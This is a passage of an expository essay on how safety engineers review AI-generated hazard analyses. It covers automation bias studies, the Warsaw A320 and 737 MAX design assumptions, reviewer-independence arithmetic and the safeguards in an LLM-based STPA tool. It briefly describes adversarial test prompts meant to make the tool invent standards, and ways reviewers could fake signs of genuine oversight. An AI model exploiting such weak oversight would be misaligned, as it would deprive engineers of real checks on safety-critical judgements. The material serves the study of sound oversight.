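SAE published the standard only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start of a multi-year project. The late publication is a better excuse for missing records than for missing work, because the documentation requirements were new but the four steps had been public since at least 2018. The scores do not separate missing records from missing work, so nobody can tell from them how much of the shortfall was only paperwork.

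The auditors also had an interest in the outcome. Thomas helped develop STPA and Young created its security version, and they concluded that the method was not at fault and recommended more training and facilitation. It is easy to verify that the team lacked training and a plan, but it is only the auditors' opinion that the project would have succeeded with them. The audit also did not test whether the team's judgements of individual scenarios were right. It does show that talented, experienced engineers may not have done the analysis on which those judgements should rest.

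### Warsaw: what counted as having landed

The braking logic of the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 contained a judgement about landings. For the ground spoilers it amounted to

landed ⇔ (both main legs compressed) ∨ (wheels on both sides above 72 knots)

According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), compressing each landing gear leg took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, and the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and thrust reversers. The lock is there because deploying either in flight could be disastrous. Its designers had in effect judged that an aircraft needing its brakes would always meet one of the conditions for releasing it.

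The pilots flew faster than normal because other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and they banked against the crosswind. The aircraft touched down on its right wheels, and its left landing-gear leg did not compress until nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

The delay was long enough to affect whether the aircraft stopped on the runway. The aircraft slowed at about 2.1 metres per second squared once its systems were working, and the investigators estimated that it needed another 310 metres to stop. If the same braking had started at first contact, at 170 knots (87.5 metres per second), it would have taken 87.5² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 metres. The aircraft touched down 770 metres along the runway, so it would have stopped at about 2,590 metres, still on the runway. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the spoilers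 would have settled the aircraft onto both legs at once.

The Commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. They had continued with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although their instruments displayed it, and they could still have abandoned the landing. The Commission said the design also affected their actions, as did a manual that lacked information on landing distances at higher speeds. It asked Airbus to analyse whether crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the logic.

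The Commission's report does not record the designers' reasons or the evidence they had. They may have considered a landing on one leg and thought it too brief to matter, or never have thought of it. The Warsaw accident is therefore good evidence that a reasonable-looking assumption about landings was false, but it gives little evidence of how the designers came to make it.

### The 737 MAX: how quickly a pilot would react

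The Boeing 737 MAX is much better documented. Its MCAS software moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's hazard analysis included MCAS operating without cause, up to the limit of its authority. For normal flight, Boeing classified this as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" that covers effects such as reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew. This classification relied on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it at once with the ordinary controls,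 and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued.

The evidence came from tests in an engineering simulator, where Boeing's team moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. The team did not simulate the causes of that movement, such as a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not experience the other effects of a faulty sensor: a control column that shakes to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. They therefore had one clear problem to solve, unlike the crews of the two flights, who faced several at once.

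Accounts differ on what the tests covered. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included MCAS's full authority. The Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, up to 0.81 degrees, and had not considered repeated activations. MCAS could command 2.5 degrees at low speed, and on the Lion Air flight it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

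Boeing expected pilots to recognise a failure within one second and react within three more, according to ThePrint's report on the same investigation. On the previous day's flight in the same aircraft, a different crew landed safely but took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, 55 times the four seconds Boeing expected.

The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis, which could have identified significant problems with the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The rating was based on the assumption about pilots, which that analysis might have exposed. A team that screens out unsafe control actions before writing any scenarios for them runs the same risk.

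The assumption that a pilot would act immediately to reduce the forces on the controls came from FAA guidance to manufacturers. Boeing applied the same assumptions to all its models, and the FAA approved the result. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators telling the victims' families that the assumptions were "consistent with current industry guidelines" but "turned out to be incorrect". A second reviewer who followed the same guidance would probably have agreed with Boeing's engineers. But a joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

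### The case for the engineers

Engineers can fairly object that accidents are a biased sample. Accident reports cover possibilities that someone wrongly dismissed, but not the thousands correctly dismissed for every aircraft that lands safely. Three accidents are compatible with an error rate of one in a hundred or one in a million, so we cannot use them to estimate the missing figure for the 320 scenarios.

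But the bias hides mistakes as well as successes. If a wrongly dismissed scenario has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident during a system's life, about 99 out of 100 such errors will never lead to an accident that reveals them. The objection also doesn't apply to the pod workshop, because Khastgir and colleagues chose their events before anyone knew what the ratings would be. It applies more to the audit, which was done because the project was already in trouble.

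The second reply is that judgement improves with training and feedback. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues had 125 safety professionals from training workshops classify 95 causes of real accidents and incidents. According to Khastgir and colleagues' summary, training made the classifications more reliable, but they still varied significantly, both between people and in the same person's answers. Rae and Alexander also report that practice questions with feedback reduce overconfidence.

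In Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts*, the biosecurity researcher Professor Burgman argues that the only guide to a person's judgement is how well they did on similar questions before. A company could test engineers on physical questions by having them predict a braking distance on ice and then measuring it the same afternoon. No such test exists for the claim that a scenario will not occur in 30 years of service. Researchers have argued for 25 years over a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Its defenders believe that experts who judge their own uncertainty well on those questions will also do so on questions whose answers are unknown. Its critics reply that the test mainly rewards skill at expressing probabilities, and that someone who knows less about the subject could score higher.

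So the reply is convincing for physical mechanisms and for knowledge of the method, where a team can quickly find out that it was wrong. Thomas and Young describe how the US Air Force took about one to two weeks to train a team and apply STPA with a facilitator before flight tests of an AI-flown aircraft. The reply is still unproven for estimates of rare events.

Finally, a tool given the same assumptions would have produced the same errors. This is plainly true of a tool that only checks a design against its specification. Given the Airbus definition of a landing, a model checker would have confirmed that the spoilers stayed locked until the aircraft had "landed". The braking logic itself automatically determined whether the aircraft was on the ground, and the pilots could not override it.

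But the point is weaker against a tool that tests assumptions. The method that Innes and colleagues used on the car door lock negates the links in a proof to find what follows. Applied to the Airbus rule, it could have produced the case of an aircraft on the runway with only one leg compressed, and an engineer would then have had to explain why that could not happen. For the 737 MAX, the simulation would have had to start with a false sensor reading and reproduce every cockpit alarm it set off. Software can easily do that, but somebody has to ask for it, and Boeing had decided to test the pilots' response to MCAS "regardless of underlying cause".

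## Arranging the review so that the engineer really judges

An engineer who reviews a tool's loss scenarios starts from the tool's list, which often has a verdict beside each entry. In experiments, such lists and verdicts changed what people in similar positions noticed and decided. The strength of the effect depends partly on the order of the work and the time allowed for it, both of which a team can choose.

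### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to search less for what it left out. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead an engineer to follow wrong advice (an error of commission), such as agreeing with a tool that a real scenario is infeasible, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission), such as a scenario missing from the tool's list. Anchoring is a related tendency to stay too close to the first figure or idea one meets, even an irrelevant one.

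*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A real tool would seldom start with a perfect run and then be wrong almost a third of the time, so these figures probably overstate the effect in practice.

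In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI system and found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate in view. On average, the experts' estimates became more accurate. But some genetic tests need at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been on the correct side of it followed the AI to the wrong side. Only 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the correct one. A verdict of feasible or infeasible also depends on a threshold, so a tool could improve engineers' estimates of a braking distance and still lead them to wrongly dismiss more scenarios.

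The 7 per cent is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so when the AI gave wrong advice, the experts must have followed it more than 7 per cent of the time. However, no group repeated the task without the AI, and some experts would have changed their minds anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw the AI's 40 would therefore end up at about 29, on the other side of the line. Giving good advice half the weight is sensible, but the experts also moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, though not as far. With a ten-second limit, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The limit did not make experts follow the AI to the wrong side of the line more often, but when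 they did follow it there, their estimates were further from the truth.

Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on the critical use of AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other. If the errors did not affect its scores on the other three cases, the drop on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Both groups had the AI's help, so the trial does not show whether physicians would have done better without it.

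There is also evidence that professionals are less susceptible to automation bias in their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. Three of the nine had experts doing tasks like their own, as did all four studies without the bias, and the evidence in those three was much weaker. Safety engineers have the expertise and a stake in the task, but they seldom learn that a scenario was wrongly dismissed, so they have little chance to discover that they trust a tool too much.

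The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work. If an engineer can accept a tool's "not feasible" with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, wrong dismissals will tend to go uncorrected. The form should instead be required for dismissing a scenario, whether the tool or the engineer proposed the dismissal.

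### Developers who review a tool's work

The closest evidence on engineers comes from software developers, who review each other's code before it goes into use. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a complete list of the planted faults, which they believed a tool had written.

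Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews kept 89 per cent of the problems it had reported. The median review found half of the planted faults, with or without ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT's own reviews contained 42 per cent of those faults on average, these developers added very little. They concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on, and their comments covered 371 different lines across all the reviews, compared with 484 in the reviews done from scratch. They saved no time either. Their median was 42 minutes, against 37 for the reviews from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant.

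The study used ChatGPT with GPT-4, and a current model would find more. Reviews that began from the complete list usually reported every planted fault, so a better tool raises the number of faults reported. But a reviewer who adds almost nothing will miss whatever even a better tool misses. Tufano and colleagues advise developers to review the code themselves first and use the tool as a further check.

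At work, having many items to review makes judging them harder. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590, when AI was helping to write much more code than before. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the surveyed developers who compared their work with the time before AI, 42 per cent more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13 per cent felt it less often. In the same comparison, 47 per cent more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19 per cent did so less often.

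Of the developers who answered the question, 78 per cent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet those who used it for reviewing found it no easier to keep up. This may be because AI doesn't help reviewers keep up, or because the busiest reviewers were the first to adopt it, and a survey can't separate the two explanations. Developers also can't easily tell how good their reviews are, because they don't see the faults they miss.

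*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts the constraint in a form that a project manager can check. If *V* is the number of items, *L* the time one proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' available time, the review is feasible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Reviewing the 320 scenarios of the earlier example at five minutes each would take almost 27 hours. Fitting them into one eight-hour day would leave 90 seconds for each. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices on the effects of time pressure. Examiners who receive a promotion get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and more of those patents turn out to be invalid. A hurried safety engineer will probably tend toward whichever answer takes less effort, and if a tool has already marked a scenario "not feasible", it takes less effort to agree.

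### The Competence Shadow

Siddique combines these effects in a mathematical model. The "competence shadow" is Siddique's term for the way a tool's analysis narrows what an engineer goes on to consider. It has four causes, each with an assumed size:

- Framing: the tool's categories define what seems relevant, so the engineer can reach only 80 per cent of the possibilities.
- Attention: checking the tool's list takes 70 per cent of the effort and leaves 30 per cent for finding what it missed.
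- Self-doubt: the engineer keeps only 70 per cent of the findings that the tool did not also have.
- Time pressure: managers who have watched a tool finish in minutes cut the engineer's time to 60 per cent.

Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. A tool trained on general robotics literature might list collisions and mechanical failures but miss the ways a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot. An engineer who starts from that list may spend their time improving the collision entries instead of looking for what the list missed.

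Suppose that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the scenarios that matter and the tool finds 65 per cent. The first three effects multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and time pressure reduces this by a further factor of 0.6. The engineer applies what is left to the 35 per cent that the tool missed:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer and the tool together find 68 per cent, 17 percentage points less than the engineer alone. Divided attention has the largest effect. If checking the list took no effort away from the search, they would find 75 per cent.

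Siddique compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Effects that remain | Share of scenarios found, according to Siddique |
|---|---|---|
| The tool goes first and the engineer reviews its list | All four | 68% |
| Engineers and tool work separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | Time pressure | 88% |
| The tool does only clerical work, such as formatting | None, unless safety questions slip into the clerical work | 84% |
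| The engineer goes first, then the tool looks for gaps | Self-doubt and time pressure | 90% |

Some of these results need correcting. Siddique says that the tool-first arrangement does no harm if the tool finds at least 74 per cent of the scenarios by itself. The paper's own formula gives a higher figure:

0.85 × (1 − 0.168 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.84

With a tool that finds 74 per cent, the engineer and the tool together would find only 76 per cent, still well below the engineer's 85 per cent. So starting from the tool's list is harmless only if the tool is almost as good as the engineer.

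The 88 per cent for separate work assumes three engineers, while the tool-first figure assumes one. Siddique's calculation sets aside 12 per cent of scenarios as a blind spot that everyone shares:

1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.879

With one engineer, 0.15³ becomes 0.15 and the formula gives 84 per cent. This is impossible, because the engineer alone finds 85 per cent and the merged list contains everything the engineer found. With three engineers and no tool, the formula gives 87.8 per cent, so the tool adds less than 0.2 points. Almost all of the apparent advantage over the tool-first arrangement comes from adding two engineers and removing the shadow.

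The comparison also leaves time pressure out of the formula for the engineer-first arrangement, although Siddique writes that it applies there too. Applying the same reduction for time pressure to each arrangement changes the ranking.

| | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% |
| Tool first | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer first, then tool | 90% | 67% |

Letting the engineer go first is 20 points better with full time but has no advantage with the shorter time, when either way of using the tool is much better than a hurried engineer alone. A company that adopts the engineer-first order but also cuts the schedule would lose the benefit. The model's estimate of the loss is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that 40 per cent less time means 40 per cent fewer findings, and engineers tend to find the obvious scenarios first.

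Siddique acknowledges that the sizes of the effects are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The code-review experiment allows a rough check. Developers found 50 per cent of the planted faults alone, and ChatGPT found 42 per cent. If the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews had kept their full ability to find what it missed, they would have found 71 per cent (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71). They found 50 per cent, so they used only about 28 per cent of that ability. Siddique's first three effects would leave 17 per cent of it. The check mixes medians with an average, and the faults that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people, but it suggests that the loss is real and large. The developers did equally well with and without ChatGPT, so the check does not support the prediction that people do worse with the tool.

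### Judging before seeing the verdict

The model scores a team only by the share of real scenarios on its final list. It assumes that the engineer keeps every correct entry the tool proposes in the tool-first arrangement, but accepts only 70 per cent of the tool's correct additions in the engineer-first arrangement. It does not cover a tool that attaches its own verdict to each scenario, but reviewers can still apply the principle behind the engineer-first arrangement by judging each scenario's feasibility before they see the tool's verdict.

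*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, argues that review is effective only if the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. A team could have its engineers write their own loss scenarios first, then add the tool's candidates. The engineers would judge the combined list without seeing the tool's scores or who proposed each entry. The tool would then show its verdicts, and the team would spend its remaining time on the disagreements. The drawback is that the engineers can't use the scores to decide what to read first, so they need enough time to review the full list.

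Where hiding the verdict is impractical, warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The colour came from the average rating of three other language models, so if all three overlooked the same fact about a machine, the light would be green and the reviewer would get no warning.

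### Two independent dismissals

The earlier example of 320 scenarios can show how a second opinion would change the number of wrong dismissals, which the Competence Shadow model does not. In that example, 96 scenarios were feasible and 224 were not. A single reviewer wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of the feasible scenarios, an average of 4.8, and wrongly kept 20 per cent of the others, or about 45.

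Suppose the team now dismisses a scenario only if two reviewers, working separately, both call it infeasible. If their errors are independent, the number of real scenarios lost is

96 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.24

This also leaves the team with more false alarms. The team now discards an infeasible scenario only if both reviewers recognise it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 36 per cent of the 224, or 81, remain. At two engineer-days each, the 36 extra false scenarios take 72 engineer-days. In return, the team discards about 4.6 fewer real scenarios, each with an expected loss of 10,000 engineer-days in that example.

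The two reviewers' judgments may not be independent, because engineers who learned from the same guidance, read the same system description and saw the same tool verdict tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows what happens as the second reviewer becomes more likely to repeat the first one's wrong dismissal. The last column gives the average loss per missed scenario at which dismissing scenarios stops being worthwhile.

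| Chance that the second reviewer repeats a wrong dismissal | Real scenarios lost | Break-even loss (engineer-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.24 | About 1,200 |
| 25% | 1.2 | About 240 |
| 50% | 2.4 | About 120 |
| 100% (same errors) | 4.8 | About 60 |

The break-even figure was about 77 for a single reviewer, and a second reviewer raises it only to about 120 if half of the errors are shared. The figure in the 100 per cent row is worse than a single reviewer's because the two reviewers are assumed to share their wrong dismissals but not their false alarms. Even with full independence, the figure is 1,200, far below 10,000, so two signatures alone do not justify dismissing a scenario in which people could die. The team still needs decisive evidence, such as a gearbox that physically limits a machine's speed.

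A team can make errors more independent by choosing reviewers who know different things. For a driverless machine on an icy road, two braking specialists would probably both get the stopping distance right and both overlook the workers who cross the route at shift changes. A braking specialist and a site supervisor are less likely to miss the same thing. (Each of them must be able to stop a dismissal, or the supervisor's objection will be lost in the specialist's calculation.)

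If the second reviewer receives only the scenarios that the first one dismissed, they know the first verdict on each. Mixing in some scenarios that the first reviewer kept would hide those verdicts, though it would take a little more time.

### Safeguards in the software

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, by Tetteh and colleagues, describes Constitutional Meta-STPA, a program that uses language models to draft an STPA and has several working safeguards. Its "constitution" is a set of 29 rules, which the developers derived by applying STPA to tools of this kind. Twenty-one of the rules govern how the language model writes the analysis, and eight govern the software around it.

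The program, not the language model, determines which entries the analysis must contain. For each command, it creates four slots, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The language model must fill each slot with either an unsafe control action or a written reason why none applies. Eight automatic checks then test for faults such as vague wording, unverified safety standards and missing statements of confidence.

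Each call to a language model adds a line to a log, with the time, the model, its settings and a digital fingerprint of the question and the answer. Another file records the exact versions of the program and the model, along with fingerprints of the system description and the rules. If someone later changes the description, its fingerprint will no longer match. By default the log does not keep the text of the question or answer, and nobody can recover it from the fingerprint. A team that may later want to know why the model proposed something has to switch on full-text storage before the run.

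If the checks find errors, the program will not produce a PDF or email the report until someone corrects them or an engineer writes a justification, which goes into the permanent record. Engineers can always open the working files to see what needs repair. Blocking the report makes it harder to pass on a faulty analysis by accident, but the program does not check whether the engineer's justification is sound.

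Tetteh and colleagues tested the rules on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard or skipping a type of unsafe control action, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. With the 21 writing rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, and the share of requests with fully safe answers rose from 10 to 80 per cent. Adding the other eight rules made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because they concern logs and exports, and the test scored only answers.

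The program also produced many more unsafe control actions with some language models than with others. On three ordinary systems, including an automatic emergency brake and an infusion pump, it produced an average of 45 with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The longer lists are not necessarily better, and no safety engineers outside the project have scored the analyses.

None of these results concerns feasibility. The program stops after listing unsafe control actions and the constraints that should prevent them, so it does not generate loss scenarios. Its eight checks cover only the text, so a well-worded but physically impossible entry could pass them all.

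In one analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 marked none of the 156 slots as "not applicable", although it seems unlikely that every command could be unsafe in all four ways. The engineers would have had to do all the rejecting. In tests with another model, DeepSeek V3, eight answers broke off too early to be usable, and the program recorded them as "not applicable" with a note in the log. If a team adapted this design to judge feasibility, that label would make a technical fault look like a dismissed scenario. "No answer" needs its own label, and an engineer should treat such a scenario as undecided.

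### Signs that nobody is judging

A review can follow every required step and still be a formality. The simplest sign is that the engineers agree with almost everything the tool concludes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often it is known to be wrong. If tests show that a tool's feasibility verdicts are wrong one time in ten, and an engineer has accepted 50 in a row, the chance that all 50 were correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

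A reviewer's agreement with a tool is harder to interpret when nobody has measured the tool's error rate. The developers who kept 89 per cent of ChatGPT's points spent as long on their reviews as those who worked alone, and many of the points were valid. By contrast, the raters of the aircraft brake analysis accepted satellite faults, which did not belong in it.

The time spent on each scenario is another indicator, and review software can record it automatically. An engineer who takes 20 seconds per scenario will finish 320 in less than two hours, but 20 seconds is barely enough to read a chain of five causes, let alone look for evidence on any of them. The median is more useful than the average here, because one long break can raise the average enough to make a hurried review look careful.

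It is also a warning sign when engineers add few scenarios to the tool's list. If a tool proposes 320 scenarios and the engineers add none, either the tool found everything or the engineers stopped looking. A team that wrote its own scenarios before seeing the tool's list can tell which by counting how many of them the tool missed.

These signs are indirect, and reviewers who know they are being measured can fake them by leaving a page open for five minutes or overruling the tool on a few harmless entries. For a more direct test, a safety manager can plant scenarios whose correct answers are known and check how the reviewers judge them.

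Some of the planted entries should be impossible scenarios that the tool appears to support, to test whether reviewers keep whatever they see. The manager also needs real scenarios falsely marked "not feasible", to test for the more dangerous error of dismissing a real hazard. Accident records are a good source of these. For example, the manager could use the landing at Warsaw to write a scenario about wheels that turn too slowly on a flooded runway, changing the names and figures so that reviewers don't recognise it.

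Twenty such real scenarios are enough to identify a reviewer who accepts every verdict, since that reviewer will get all 20 wrong, but too few to show that a reviewer is good. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of real scenarios still has a 36 per cent chance of getting all 20 right (0.95²⁰). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, the reviewer would have to judge 59 without a mistake. A company could collect that many over several projects. It must list the planted entries separately and remove them after each review, so that no invented scenario stays in the safety file.

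## Which judgements a tool may settle without an engineer

All the review arrangements described so far end with a person judging each scenario. Innes and colleagues argue that engineers must be responsible for any safety decision, so "it must be an engineer that judges" whether a loss scenario is feasible.

### From being responsible to doing the judging

People answer for many results they did not produce, so the conclusion does not follow from that premise alone. An engineer who approves the software for a car's brakes has usually reviewed the source code but not the machine code that the brake computer runs, which a program called a compiler translated from the source. If the brakes fail because of a compiler error, the engineer and the company still have to answer for them, yet nobody thinks engineers should translate the code by hand. In Innes and colleagues' door-lock example, a program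 likewise checks that the safety requirement follows from the assumptions, and no engineer has to repeat the proof.

So the argument needs a further premise to explain why judging feasibility differs from compiling. That premise might be that people can answer for a decision only if they understand it and can reverse it. An engineer doesn't follow every step a compiler takes, but knows what it should do, has evidence that it does so, and can test the result. Engineers can understand some judgements of feasibility in the same way. For example, they can check once that a stopping-distance formula is right and then answer for every result it gives within its limits. But if a language model returns "infeasible" with a paragraph of reasons, the engineer doesn't know how often such verdicts are wrong, and has to judge the scenario to find out whether this one is.

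A tool's wrong dismissal is harder to reverse than a compiler's mistake. The compiler's mistake often shows up when the software is tested, whereas a wrong dismissal may produce no symptom before an accident. This is a good reason to require a record and a condition for reopening whenever a tool dismisses a scenario. It is a weaker reason to require an engineer each time, since engineers' wrong dismissals are just as hard to notice.

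Another possible premise is that engineers know things the model omits. They often do. In one case, safety engineers knew that a car was travelling downhill, which the description given to the language models apparently left out. Siddique argues that more documents would not close the gap. Operational experience, a feel for context and judgement of risk come from seeing how one's predictions turn out, and it is an open question whether an AI system can approximate them. In Siddique's example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia.

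But engineers seldom see how their predictions about rare accidents turn out either. Someone else may also have the missing knowledge, such as a site supervisor who has watched workers cut across a machine's route. The premise therefore supports asking whoever has that knowledge. It does not apply when outside knowledge could not change the answer, as when two entries in a list are identical.

The last candidate is that a model cannot check its own assumptions. This is true of a formal proof. The door-lock program assumed that a moving car's wheels turn, and further deduction from that assumption could not have shown it to be false. A different model could, as the driving simulator did in the work of Innes and colleagues. A test on a wet track can in turn check the simulator's own assumptions, such as those about friction. The chain of checks ends in a measurement, and an engineer's opinion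 is not a substitute for one. Boeing's engineers also had a model of how fast pilots would react, and reasoning from that model did not show them that it was wrong.

Together, the three premises support the conclusion that an engineer must decide which kinds of judgement to leave to a tool, on what evidence, and what should prompt a review. None of them shows that an engineer must judge every scenario.

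### The case for delegation

The simplest argument for delegating these judgements to a tool is volume. An STPA can produce thousands of results, and one engineer spending five minutes on each of 5,000 scenarios would need more than ten weeks. Each significant design change could require repeating much of that work, which a program can do overnight.

A program that applies a fixed rule is also consistent. When groups of experts rated the hazards of a driverless pod without such rules, their safety levels matched in only two of 12 comparisons. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input on every run, and its thousandth answer is as careful as its first, which no tired reviewer can manage. If the rule contains a mistake, correcting it once corrects every verdict that depended on it. (Language models do not fully share this advantage, since two runs can give different answers.)

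The usual compromise is to let the tool advise and the engineer decide. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, this does not combine the strengths of both. They pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so a *g* of −0.5 means half a standard deviation worse.

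| What the combination is compared with | Which tasks | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | All | −0.23 |
| | Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| | Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| | Those in which people did better than AI | +0.46 |
| | Those in which AI did better than people | −0.54 |

In one of these experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In the same experiment, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time on their own, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied. If a tool became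 better than engineers at judging feasibility, giving engineers the final decision could therefore make the verdicts worse.

This is the best empirical argument for delegation, but it depends on knowing whether the engineer or the tool is better at the task, and nobody has measured that for judging the feasibility of loss scenarios. The pooled experiments also include little delegation. Only three split a task between people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

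A newer analysis of the same experiments is more encouraging about joint work in general, but less so about hazard analysis. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that most participants never learned whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.3, though the uncertainty includes zero). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain the results. Still, an engineer who reads a tool's reasons for calling a scenario infeasible, and never finds out whether the tool was right, is working under the conditions that went with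 the worst results.

A third option, besides delegating to the tool or taking its advice, is to combine independent judgements from engineers and the tool. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and machines for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people with AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two make different mistakes. Berger and colleagues likewise describe such gains as well documented when people and AI judge independently and a formula combines their answers. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found arose when people worked with the machine's output. Engineers who judge a scenario before they see the tool's answer keep most of that independence but save no time.

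### When AI outperforms the professionals

AI has also recently judged better than trained people in medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives generalist doctors' scores as 22 per cent without reference material and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47.

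The comparison somewhat favours the system. 박 relays an objection from TechCrunch, a technology news site, that specialists or whole teams would handle such cases in a real hospital. A fair test for hazard analysis would likewise compare a tool with a brake specialist on brakes. But the system's lead of 47 percentage points over doctors with reference material is large, and it would be unwise to assume that a tool could not similarly outperform safety engineers.

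The larger difference is that these cases had known answers. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation scored each result against an expected diagnosis and did not establish how patients would fare. Patients who receive a wrong diagnosis also tend to come back, which gives the doctor a chance to learn of the mistake, but a team that wrongly dismisses a loss scenario has no similar follow-up.

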